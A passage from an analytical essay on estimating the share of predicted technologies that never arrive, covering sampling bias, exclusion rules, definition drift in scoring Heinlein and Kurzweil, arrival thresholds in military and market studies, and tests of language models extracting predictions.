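The Big Three are famous for their stories, but their fame may still depend on how their predictions turned out. Another commenter on Karnofsky's essay suggested that people decide which science fiction is classic decades after it appears, and by then they exclude writers whose imagined futures have come to look ridiculous. He thought C. S. Lewis's space trilogy, for example, were good books but not great science fiction, because Lewis's idea of space now seems so wrong. If the commenter is right about how writers become classics, the sample contains too many good forecasters and its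 non-arrival rate is too low. Leaving out the fiction helps only if a writer's stories and essays draw on different ideas about the future, and they probably don't. A third commenter pointed out that Asimov was also a well-known futurologist whom television programmes often invited to talk about what was coming.

Choosing by fame can also favor bold predictions, as it may have done with the famous AI predictions. Arb's data collector said in the discussion that the three writers had a huge bias towards being entertaining instead of accurate, which would make the non-arrival rate too high. Among the predictions that Arb rated as difficult and could settle, Heinlein got 1 of 17 right, which fits this explanation, but Asimov got 10 of 21 right, which doesn't.

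The two effects work in opposite directions and nobody knows their size, so a compiler who starts from today's famous names can't say whether the resulting rate is too high or too low. It would be better to choose people by how well known they were when they wrote. For example, the contributors to one magazine's special issue on the year 2000 would include some people readers still recognise and many they have forgotten. This avoids the problem of classics but not the bias towards bold claims, because bold claims helped people get published in 1960 too.

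### What exclusion does to the rate

Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why past long-range forecasts teach us little, and two of them are about predictions that are hard to score. Many predictions are too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of many separate ones. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1980, for example, 400 cities were forecast to have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers' sources had no figures for exactly that year.

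Muehlhauser's other reasons are that forecasters rarely say how confident they are, that there is seldom a simple method to compare them with, that they had little incentive to be accurate, that studies rarely reveal why some forecasts did better than others, and that past exercises may not resemble present ones. These are serious obstacles to measuring forecasters' skill, which was his aim. They matter less for a non-arrival rate, because a technology either came or did not, whatever its forecaster's incentives were. Unstated confidence still matters somewhat, since a passing "possibly" counts as much as a firm promise. The last reason is the reference class problem again. Of all his reasons, only vagueness and missing records change the list itself.

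Dropping cases leaves the success rate unbiased only if the dropped cases would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Mullins's researchers did not reach a verdict on 326 of their 761 assessable forecasts. The success rate among the rest was 35%, but over all 761 it would have been 63% if every one of the 326 had succeeded and 20% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but the data are consistent with any rate in between.

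Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. The table covers only the predictions about what technology could do. It gives the share that were wrong when those cases are handled his way and in two other ways.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share wrong, leaving out the ambiguous | Share wrong, counting them as right | Share wrong, counting them as wrong |
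|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 27% | 17% | 52% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 49% | 42% | 57% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 59% | 50% | 65% |
| All three | 110 | 106 | 43 | 49% | 41% | 58% |

Asimov looks the most impressive of the three largely because a third of his entries don't count. If near misses count as misses, he was wrong about half the time.

The effect of a rule against vague predictions is less certain. Vague predictions are easier to fulfil, so dropping them should raise the failure rate. But Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. This suggests that excluding slightly unclear predictions makes little difference, but nobody knows how predictions too vague to judge turned out.

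A rule that excludes undated predictions is a worse idea. A non-arrival rate should cover the claim that machines will one day think, even if the forecaster doesn't say when. Dropping such claims leaves only the people who named a year, who may be the more confident forecasters Cuth describes. Arb kept the undated predictions and generally gave each one the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. This keeps the cases but assigns deadlines that the forecasters didn't give, and a compiler who only wants to know whether the technology has arrived doesn't need them.

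Applying several sensible filters together can leave very few predictions. Karnofsky also reports results for predictions that were about technology, were rated as difficult and had a definite date. These filters cut the Big Three's 458 entries to 25, and the share that were right, among those with a clear verdict, rises from 44% to 61% (11 of 18). So few cases are weak evidence about the writers, but the change shows why the filters have to be chosen before the predictions are scored, since anyone choosing them afterwards could report either figure.

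Some predictions describe things that already existed. The 1964 RAND report in Mullins's collection predicted that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading the prediction. A compiler may reasonably exclude such cases as trivial, but each exclusion removes an arrival and so raises the non-arrival rate.

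Arb made its exclusions visible and paid readers for finding mistakes. One reader asked why Asimov would have predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent space cities within ten years. The data collector checked the book, found that the passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000, and moved the prediction to a separate sheet for unresolved cases. Without the correction, the list would have included a failed prediction that Asimov never made. Inviting corrections could also bias the list, because readers are more likely to query verdicts that surprise them, but a public log at least lets others see which way the corrections shifted the results.

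### What a complete archive leaves out

A compiler who does all this has a fair sample of predictions, but not of possible technologies, because forecasters write about what excites them. In *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that futurists' worst failures were the things they never predicted, such as home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another objected that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" has networked home computers and something like a search engine. Someone replied that pulp magazines printed so many varied stories that one could find a match for almost any invention. Searching old fiction for inventions that exist now is selection on the outcome, so Leinster's success doesn't show that forecasters predicted most of what was later invented.

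For AGI this gap usually doesn't matter. AGI is an exciting technology that people have predicted for decades, so the forecaster wants to know how often exciting, predicted technologies arrive. Adding dull inventions and complete surprises would make that estimate worse.

The gap does matter if someone uses the rate to support a broader claim, for example that humanity will never build a third of what physics allows. It also matters if someone takes a rate from a different population, such as the share of industrial research projects that reach the market, and applies it to AGI. Excitement may also affect the outcome, because it attracts money and talent. Companies are spending enormous sums on AGI, while many of the technologies predicted in old magazines never had more than one columnist promoting them. A compiler with a complete list can allow for this by recording which technologies attracted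 serious effort and calculating their rate separately. As with the other rules, the compiler has to decide what counts as serious effort before checking how the predictions turned out.

### Estimating what the compilers missed

Even a careful reader overlooks some of the predictions in a source. Two people can estimate how many by going through the same source separately and comparing their lists. Suppose Ana finds 60 predictions, Ben finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's predictions. If he was equally good at finding the others, he found half of all there were, and since he found 50, the source contains about 100. Between them they have 80, so about 20 are missing. In general:

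estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number on both

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes independence: Ben is equally likely to find a prediction whether or not Ana found it. In practice, compilers usually tend to find the same predictions. Both will notice one in a headline, and both may miss one in the middle of an article on another subject. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. The calculation also goes wrong if Ana and Ben talk to each other, use the same search terms or disagree about what counts as one prediction.

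Once both lists are final, Ana and Ben can score the predictions and repeat the calculation separately for technologies that arrived and those that did not:

| Outcome | Ana's list | Ben's list | On both | On either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not arrived | 30 | 24 | 20 | 34 | 36 |
| Arrived | 30 | 26 | 10 | 46 | 78 |
| Sum | 60 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 114 |

The combined list has a non-arrival rate of 34 ÷ 80, or 43%. The corrected rate is 36 ÷ 114, or 32%. Ana and Ben missed about two failures and 32 successes, perhaps because of hindsight bias. The first estimate of the total, 100, was lower than the 114 found by estimating failures and successes separately, because both of them found failures more easily than successes. The corrected rate is rough because only ten successes appear on both lists, and this method can't measure predictions outside the source, however much the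 lists overlap.

### Language models as compilers

Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them for collecting the data. Spicer, who was working for the forecasting organisation Sage, tested whether language models could do the later steps of extracting and scoring the predictions. He gave OpenAI's o1 model a *Toronto Star* article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions.

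The model listed 15 predictions, all of which matched something on Arb's list, but some were duplicates, so together they covered only ten of Arb's 14. If we count the model's list as ten distinct predictions, the overlap formula gives 14 × 10 ÷ 10 = 14, which suggests that Arb missed nothing. This is weak evidence, because Asimov's predictions in the article were fairly explicit and so easy for both to find. The four that the model left out are more informative. Two were about birth rates, which Spicer suspects the model didn't count as technology. The other two were a space station and a return to the Moon, which he thinks it merged with similar entries. If he is right, the model and Arb's readers differed over what to exclude and what to count as a duplicate, and a compiler should settle both in writing at the start.

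After Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, the model gave the same score as Arb for seven of the ten matched predictions. Repeated runs of o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article. The older GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Two runs of the same model are not independent, because they will tend to overlook the same things, so they can't serve as Ana and Ben.

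A language model's training data also includes the outcomes of many predictions, so the model may recognise a prediction more easily if it came true. Human readers have the same weakness. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, a LessWrong post, applied Arb's scoring scheme to a single AI forecast and tested OpenAI's o3-mini on extracting and resolving the forecast's predictions. The model's training data ended in October 2023, which limited the predictions it could resolve. An early cutoff would help with extraction, because successes missing from the training data can't bias which predictions the model picks out.

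The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy worked on a larger scale and with a better sampling frame. His *HN Time Capsule* covers every front page from December 2015 of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, for a total of 930 articles with their comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 compared what people had said with what had happened since, at a cost of about $60. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), Karpathy recalls that the idea came from a link to the front page of ten years before, so the date determined the sample. Users had voted the articles onto the front page in 2015, before anyone knew the outcomes. The project grades commenters' foresight rather than counting technologies, so it gives no non-arrival rate, but someone compiling a list could calculate one from the same pages.

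Some publications have also begun to check their own past forecasts. The Economist used AI to check those in its leaders, the editorials that state the magazine's own view. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and each new edition grades the last set. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Publishing every verdict prevents the report's authors from leaving out their failures, though they still grade their own predictions. Each prediction had only twelve months to come true, so the 23 misses are very weak evidence that anything will never happen.

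## Fixing what each prediction was about

Even with a fair sample of predictions, a rater has to decide which technology each one described before scoring it. Definition drift is a change in the meaning of a technology's name between prediction and scoring. The non-arrival rate falls if the meaning widens, because raters then count things the predictor never had in mind as arrivals, and rises if the meaning narrows, because raters then reject things the predictor would have accepted.

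Suppose that 40 of 100 predicted technologies failed to arrive in the sense their predictors intended. A generous rater who finds a loose match for ten of the failures reports a 30% failure rate. A strict rater who rejects ten of the successes over details reports 50%. Both may be right about which technologies exist, so checking those facts would not reveal their errors.

### Function, form and components

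Around 1950, in an article about the year 2000, Heinlein predicted a house telephone that would record messages, answer simple inquiries and "transmit vision". Few households have a telephone with a picture, but people make video calls on mobile phones and laptops every day. A rater will therefore record a non-arrival if they look for the object, but an arrival if they look for its function.

Function is the better test here, because Heinlein described what a telephone would do and said almost nothing about the equipment. In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, Wright (2007), a science-fiction writer defending Heinlein's record, gave the prediction top marks because he could do his banking through an automated telephone menu, and didn't mention the pictures.

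Judging predictions by function rather than appearance can change how accurate they seem as a group. A set of French pictures from 1899 showed life in the year 2000. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one person called most of the pictures' predictions comically bad, and another replied that more than half were accurate if judged by function and not by how they looked.

A rater who judges a prediction by function still has to consider the whole function. In 1964 Asimov expected the 2014 World's Fair to show ballet in a slowly turning transparent cube, so that people could watch from every angle. Arb marked this as wrong. One commenter objected that 3D television existed by about 2014, and another that a virtual-reality headset sold that year could show a life-size ballerina. Arb's data collector replied that, as far as they knew, 3D televisions did not let viewers change their point of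 view. The headset comes closer to fulfilling the prediction, because its picture changes as the wearer moves.

A rater can also widen a prediction by accepting one component in place of the whole system. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb at first marked this as right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots. A commenter objected that Heinlein seemed to mean a central computer actively controlling the planes. The data collector agreed and changed the score to ambiguous, but the commenter considered the prediction a complete miss, and Wright also called it a clear miss. The commenter and Wright have the better case, since Heinlein himself complained in 1980 that Congress had refused to buy such a system. Components usually arrive before the systems that need them, so a compiler who accepts components will count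 very few technologies as failures.

### Splitting and merging predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, but counts of its predictions differ. Early in 2010 Kurzweil counted 108, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October his count was 147, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied famous AI predictions, counted 172 in the same book for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

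Two of Kurzweil's predictions were that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first false and the second true, which makes Kurzweil half right if we count both. But a conventional road is not a new technology, so a list of predicted technologies should include only the prediction about intelligent roads, which was marked false.

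Merging technologies into one prediction can also hide an arrival. Kurzweil expected neural networks and genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating evolution, to be in wide use by 2019. Luu, who checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions, marked this one wrong because of the word "and". Neural networks were in wide use by then, so a list with separate entries for the two technologies would include an arrival that Luu's scoring leaves out.

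The most misleading count lists successes separately but groups failures together. One of Armstrong's commenters imagined four statements, three of which depend on the first. If all four come true, the forecaster can claim four successes. If the first fails and the others fail with it, the forecaster may count only one failure. If a list contains one such group that came true and one that failed, consistent counting gives a non-arrival rate of 50%, but this method gives one failure in five, or 20%. A critic who does the reverse gets 80%. To prevent this, the compiler can give a separate entry to each technology that could have arrived without the others, and finalize the list before scoring any entry.

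### Nanotechnology

The meaning of a technology's name can change. When the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, he used it to mean molecular manufacturing, which is building things by placing individual atoms in designed arrangements. In a later edition of his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalls that within a few years of the book's first publication, many people took the word to mean the highest of high technologies.

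The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 with a much wider definition. The definition, as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, covers the "understanding and control of matter" at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where matter behaves in unusual ways that allow new uses. It doesn't require placing atoms one by one. Modern computer chips have features well within that size range.

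Suppose someone who had just read Drexler's book predicted in 1990 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2020. The prediction came true under the official definition but not under Drexler's, because no factory yet builds products atom by atom to a design. Drexler's definition is the right one for this forecaster. A forecaster writing after 2001 could have meant either, so the compiler has to look for clues in the surrounding text, such as a mention of molecular machines.

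Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* describes the conflict between Drexler's supporters and mainstream scientists as partly a dispute over definitions. The institute is on Drexler's side, but the two definitions clearly differ, whoever describes them. A rater who looks up "nanotechnology" today can use the official definition in good faith and record an arrival that the forecaster would have denied. This can happen without anyone widening the word to rescue a forecast.

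### What Heinlein meant by space travel

Raters can disagree even about a phrase whose meaning has hardly changed. In a line that Arb dates to 1949, Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb's rater took this to mean travel for large numbers of people and marked it wrong. The commenter who had questioned the radar net thought any space travel should count, since Heinlein was writing eight years before the first satellite. On that reading Heinlein was right, because people were flying in space by 1961.

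Arb's data collector replied by quoting the text around the line, in which a husband tells his wife that when she is as old and frail as her Aunt Jane, she will "go to the Moon and like it". The commenter then found the article, where the prediction came in the middle of a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon. This made the commenter considerably more inclined to read the prediction as being about mass travel, though Heinlein could still have argued that his words literally covered any space travel.

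A second line was harder to interpret from context. Heinlein said that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, C.O.D. (cash on delivery), and "yours when you pay for it". The data collector thought this meant travel so cheap and normal that an ordinary customer could order it. The commenter read it as a conditional prediction that the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it, and Wright had read it similarly. On this reading, Heinlein could be right even if nobody ever paid for the trip.

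The notes Heinlein added to his predictions in the 1960s and in 1980 don't settle what he meant. In the first set he wrote that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high", which suggests that government spaceflight counted. But the commenter noticed that this could also count against him, because governments had paid and no human had reached another planet. A predictor's later explanations are weak evidence, since by then he knows which meaning would make him look good.

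A few such disputes can noticeably change the results for a small record. Of Heinlein's predictions about what technology could do, 59% were wrong. Rescoring just two of the wrong ones as right would lower that share to 53%.

### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's predictions have received scores from 94% down to 7%.

| Scored by | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's first count, in IEEE Spectrum | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3%, plus 3% partly right |
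| Kurzweil's later count | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers, also in Armstrong | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Armstrong's volunteers rated each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. The table combines true with weakly true, and false with weakly false. The second group came from Youtopia, a website for volunteers, and rated the same book considerably more harshly. Luu counted only 506 ratings in the first group, about three per statement, and they were unevenly spread because people could choose which statements to rate.

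Kurzweil's supporters quote an accuracy rate of 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, repeated that figure and cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked that list and got 7%, or 11% with some borderline cases included. But the Wikipedia list differs from the set of 147 predictions that Kurzweil had scored, since it includes many for 2019. We therefore can't tell how much of the 79-point gap between 86% and 7% is due to definitions and how much is due to dates.

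Armstrong's figures allow a better comparison because they cover the same book and year as Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's 86% includes 8 points for predictions he called "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. The 42% from Armstrong's first group is 44 points lower, and by Kurzweil's own labels, lateness explains at most 8 of those points. The gap with the second group is 56 points, of which lateness again explains at most 8.

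Definitions probably account for much of the rest. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people wore iPods on their sleeves and could buy jackets with many pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the devices in a person's pockets and on their desk, including the printer. He expected the number to pass a dozen very soon because he also counted each core of a multi-core processor as a computer.

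But some of the gap may come from disagreements about facts. As one of Armstrong's commenters pointed out, volunteers may not have known about recent products, and Kurzweil may have thought some products were more widespread than they were. Raters who agree on what a technology is can also disagree about the arrival criterion, such as how many people must use the technology before it is "common".

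A definition is too wide if it makes a prediction true before the prediction was made. John Rennie applied this test in IEEE Spectrum to Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If smartphones and tablets count as computers disappearing, the prediction had already come true, because smartphones, pocket computers and tablets were on sale in 2005. Luu makes a similar point about Kurzweil's forecast of computer displays in eyeglasses by 2009. If a few specialised users are enough, pilots with head-mounted displays had already fulfilled it in 1999.

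Some predictions on Luu's list were just early. Kurzweil expected a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, and Luu thinks speech recognition became accurate enough for use on a computer, with major corrections, around 2013. The technology arrived, but long after Kurzweil's date. Luu's 93% is therefore the share of predictions that missed, and it would be far too high as an estimate of the share of technologies that never arrive, even for someone who accepted all of Luu's definitions.

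### Writing the definition before scoring

For each entry, the compiler should copy the predictor's exact words and enough of the surrounding text to show what the prediction was about. The entry for Heinlein's line on space travel would include the mention of hospitals on the Moon, and an entry for a nanotechnology prediction would include its date and any description of the machines. The compiler then uses this material to define the predicted technology before looking up what happened. The definition should list the essential features and include examples of things that would and would not count.

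Heinlein partly clarified one of his own predictions, that manlike robots would not come soon, if ever. In the 1960s he admitted that someone could dispute this by choosing a convenient definition of "manlike", so he added that he didn't mean a machine that plays chess. Deep Blue's 1997 victory therefore doesn't count against his prediction.

Writing the definition first is only a partial safeguard, because the compiler already knows that video calls exist. It helps to have one person write the definitions from the old texts and other people do the scoring. Rennie's check is also useful. If a definition was already satisfied when the predictor wrote, either the definition is too wide or the prediction was about something that already existed.

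At least two raters should then score every entry separately, and the compiler should publish the scores they gave before discussing the entries. Suppose Ana and Ben each record 30 non-arrivals among 100 entries and agree on 84 of the entries. Two people who each picked 30 at random would agree on about 58, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Ana and Ben agree on 26 more than that, out of a possible 42 more, and this proportion, 62%, is called Cohen's kappa.

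The result also depends on how the compiler combines the scores. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false, and about 12% of the individual ratings were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Luu calls the 12% meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That objection is weaker here than for the 2009 predictions, because most volunteers rated all 105. Averaging also moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, which reduced the share rated false to 32 of 105, or 30%. Publishing every rating lets others check how much the result depends on this choice.

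Some people think explicit definitions do more harm than good. The AI researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, criticised an Open Philanthropy report on the risks of nanotechnology for opening with the US government's definition. He argued that the report's reasoning relied on an intuitive idea of nanotechnology that the definition did not capture. If the report had relied only on the definition, he argued, it could have replaced "nanotechnology" with a made-up word such as "flgurgle" and lost nothing. Wentworth thinks people usually do better to give examples and say they mean things like those.

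Wentworth is right that a borrowed definition can miss what a predictor meant, as the official definition of nanotechnology does with Drexler. But a rater who relies on intuition also uses a definition, and can change it from one case to the next without anyone noticing. Taking the definition from the predictor's own text and including examples answers most of Wentworth's objection. If the definition still seems to miss the point once the outcome is known, the compiler can record the problem and show the result under both the original definition and a revised one, but should not quietly rewrite the original.

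Where the text of a prediction supports more than one meaning, the compiler should write a narrow definition and a wide one and score the entry under both. For Heinlein's prediction of space travel, the narrow definition would require trips for ordinary people, and the wide one would accept any human spaceflight. Suppose a list has 100 technologies, of which 60 arrived under both definitions, 15 arrived only under the wide one, and 25 arrived under neither. The non-arrival rate is 25% under the wide definitions and 40% under the narrow ones. The compiler should report both rates and name the 15 technologies that account for the difference.

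## Deciding what counts as arrival

Two raters can agree on exactly what a flying car is and still disagree about whether it has arrived, because one is waiting for a test flight and the other for a dealership. The arrival criterion has to say which of them is right. The usual thresholds, from easiest to hardest, are:

1. Laboratory demonstration: someone makes the technology work under conditions they control.
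2. Qualified prototype: a complete system passes tests meant to show that it can do its real job.
3. Product on sale: a customer can buy the technology, or pay for a service that uses it.
4. Niche use: some group uses it regularly.
5. Wide adoption: a stated share of the people or organisations it was meant for use it.
6. Large market: its yearly sales pass a stated sum.

A stricter threshold for arrival can raise the non-arrival rate but can't lower it, because any technology that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. Suppose that of 100 listed technologies, 90 have worked in a laboratory, 70 of those have gone on sale, and 25 of those are in wide use. The non-arrival rate, the share of listed technologies that haven't arrived, is 10% if arrival means working in a laboratory, 30% if it means going on sale, and 75% if it means wide use.

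This holds only if the list stays the same and the thresholds are nested, which they sometimes aren't. For example, an intelligence agency may use a system for years that nobody offers for sale, so the system passes the fourth threshold, regular use, but fails the third, being on sale. The compiler can restore the nesting by counting regular use as a pass on every easier threshold.

### Military forecasts scored by readiness

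Kott and Perconti (2018), who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, set a fairly lenient threshold for arrival in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that predicted the military technology of 2020 and chose five, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out vague statements, naval and air technologies, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything too sensitive to check in open literature. Merging similar predictions left 81 statements. They also removed the caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available".

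A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had met one of three conditions:

- A prototype had reached level 8 on the US Defense Department's nine-level scale of technology readiness, meaning that someone had built the actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations.
- A company offered the system for sale.
- Someone was using it in operations, even experimentally.

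Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements, each covering only the fields they knew, so every statement had between 4 and 10 raters. They scored statements from 0 ("not true at all") to 1, with 0.5 meaning "half true". For example, six raters gave 0.5 and one gave 0 to the statement that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. Where raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than a simple average, giving extra weight to the raters who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

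The same 81 statements then gave several success rates:

| What counts as success | Statements | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half true | 59 | 73% | 27% |
| Average of all scores | (all 81) | 0.76 | 24% |
| At least half true | 66 | 81% | 19% |
| A promising and active direction of research | 72 | 89% | 11% |

Kott and Perconti present the last three as measures of accuracy. The first comes from a statistical test of whether information technologies had done better than physical ones (they had). Seven statements scored exactly 0.5, and they account for the whole difference between 73% and 81%.

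The 89% shouldn't be used as an arrival rate. Fusion would pass this test without any commercial plants, because fusion research is active and still making progress. The measure is useful to a research manager who wants to know whether the forecasts pointed to worthwhile projects, which is how Kott and Perconti use it.

Even the other figures only approximate an arrival rate, because some statements predicted that a technology would not arrive. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others predicted an aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft. When a prediction like the first comes true, it raises accuracy because the technology did not arrive. A non-arrival rate calculated from these data should exclude predictions of non-arrival.

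### Readiness or adoption

Kott and Perconti chose readiness because armies often don't field a new weapon until they need it. Wide use then depends on whether a war has broken out, so a forecaster who understood the engineering perfectly could still be wrong about the politics. They stopped one level short of the top of the readiness scale because level 9 requires successful missions. They also found readiness easier to judge and more objective than impact or adoption, and they recommend it for assessing technology forecasts generally.

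A technology can be ready long before it is widely adopted. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observes that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. One of his examples is IPv6, a set of internet rules that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old system was going to run out of addresses. It faced no technical obstacles, yet at the end of 2017 it carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on the category. A rater who defined arrival as wide adoption would have recorded that IPv6 had not arrived after 21 years, even though it worked.

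Most predictors promise something that people will use, and whether they do is often the best evidence of whether it works well enough. A prototype can pass its tests and still cost too much, break too often or need too many technicians. Customers discover these problems, but a panel reading open literature may miss them, especially since the system's developers write much of that literature. Kott and Perconti's raters could also have been generous because they were technical leaders in an organisation that develops such systems, but the study has no outside panel to compare them with.

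The argument is convincing for weapons, because demand for them depends heavily on events unrelated to engineering. It is weaker for a household robot. If nobody buys one for thirty years, the most likely explanation is that it isn't good or cheap enough, and the person who predicted it would probably admit that.

### Market size

At the other end of the scale, Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, judged predictions by sales. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named ten "breakthrough technologies" in 2001 and ten more in each year from 2003 to 2005. Funk looked up the size of the market for each, mostly in 2015. He excluded seven of the 40, including "enviromatics" and "untangling code", because he found no sales data and concluded that the terms were too broad or vague.

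His results make it possible to move the threshold and watch the rate change:

| Yearly sales needed to count as arrived | Technologies that passed | Non-arrival rate among the 33 | Rate if the excluded seven count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 19 | 42% | 53% |
| Over $1 billion | 12 | 64% | 70% |
| Over $10 billion | 4 | 88% | 90% |

Funk emphasises the $10 billion line. At one point he writes that only one of the 40 crossed it, but that is the number above $100 billion. Quantum cryptography and brain-machine interfaces both exist and each had sales between $100 million and $1 billion, but they count as arrivals only in the first of the table's three rows.

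Funk has a good reason for using a market test. The editors had promised technologies that would soon have "a profound impact on the economy" and on daily life, and a product with tiny sales seldom has that effect. He based the test on the prediction itself, as a compiler should. But he chose the exact dollar threshold himself, and raising it from $100 million to $10 billion changes the non-arrival rate by 46 percentage points.

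Sales are also a poor measure for some entries. One of the 40 "breakthroughs" was cell-phone viruses, which Funk puts in the group with sales under $100 million, but viruses can be widespread without anyone buying them. Free software can also be widely used and bring in almost no revenue. Sales figures also depend on the search term used to find them. Funk searched for "big data" for the entry "data mining", and for "smart grid" for "power grid control". Both are among the four big successes, so the success rate at the strictest threshold depends partly on how broadly he interpreted those two names.

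### Adoption shares and date windows

TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, defines arrival by a share of users instead of a sum of money. It forecasts the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, the project's validation studies found that forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by up to one year in one direction or three in the other. These studies measured errors in dates, so they don't give a rate of non-arrival, but someone compiling a list of predicted technologies can use the same threshold.

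Anyone who counts a technology as having arrived when it reaches 30% adoption has to say 30% of what, and where. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that fully electric cars made up 89% of new cars sold in Norway in 2024, but less than 8.5% in the United States in 2025. With a threshold of 30% of new sales, the electric car has arrived in Norway but not in the United States, although drivers in both countries can buy much the same cars. Both figures would be lower as shares of all cars on the road. For a hospital scanner, the sensible denominator is hospitals, because households don't buy scanners.

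Fye and colleagues' 2013 study used the same date window as Mullins, which allows an error of 30% of the forecast period. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded when the forecast period was ten years or less, and only 14% when it was longer.

The 14% measures how often technologies arrived close to the predicted date. The other 86% includes technologies that came early, came late or had not come at all, so reading it as a non-arrival rate would be badly wrong. For a forecast made in 2000 for 2020, the allowed error is six years, so the technology has to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Arrival in 2012 or 2028 counts as a failure.

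A stricter threshold for arrival can lower the failure rate when forecasts must also come true within a window around the predicted date. Suppose a technology predicted for 2020 worked as a prototype in 2010 and went on sale in 2016, and the window includes 2016 but not 2010. The forecast fails if a prototype counts as arrival, but succeeds if the technology has to be on sale. The rule that stricter thresholds raise the failure rate therefore holds only when the date of arrival doesn't matter.

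Kott and Perconti note that their score of 0.76 is far higher than the 14% Fye and colleagues found. Some of that gap must come from the scoring, since Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that arrived by 2020, however early.

### Thresholds written in advance

Brooks wrote down his thresholds before he knew the outcomes. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Each prediction is dated "no earlier than" a given time, "by" a given time, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050.

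The best entries split one technology into stages with separate dates, so a rater can't swap one threshold for another unnoticed. For a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He expected that any US resident with enough money could buy a flying car no earlier than 2036, and that flying cars would make up 0.01% of US cars, or about 26,000 vehicles, no earlier than 2042. He put 0.1% beyond 2050.

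Brooks's predictions about driverless cars concern "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and he said the true test is whether the owners of such services are making money. Most of his predictions say that something won't happen before a certain year, so this demanding standard makes him right more often, just as Kurzweil's loose standards made Kurzweil right more often.

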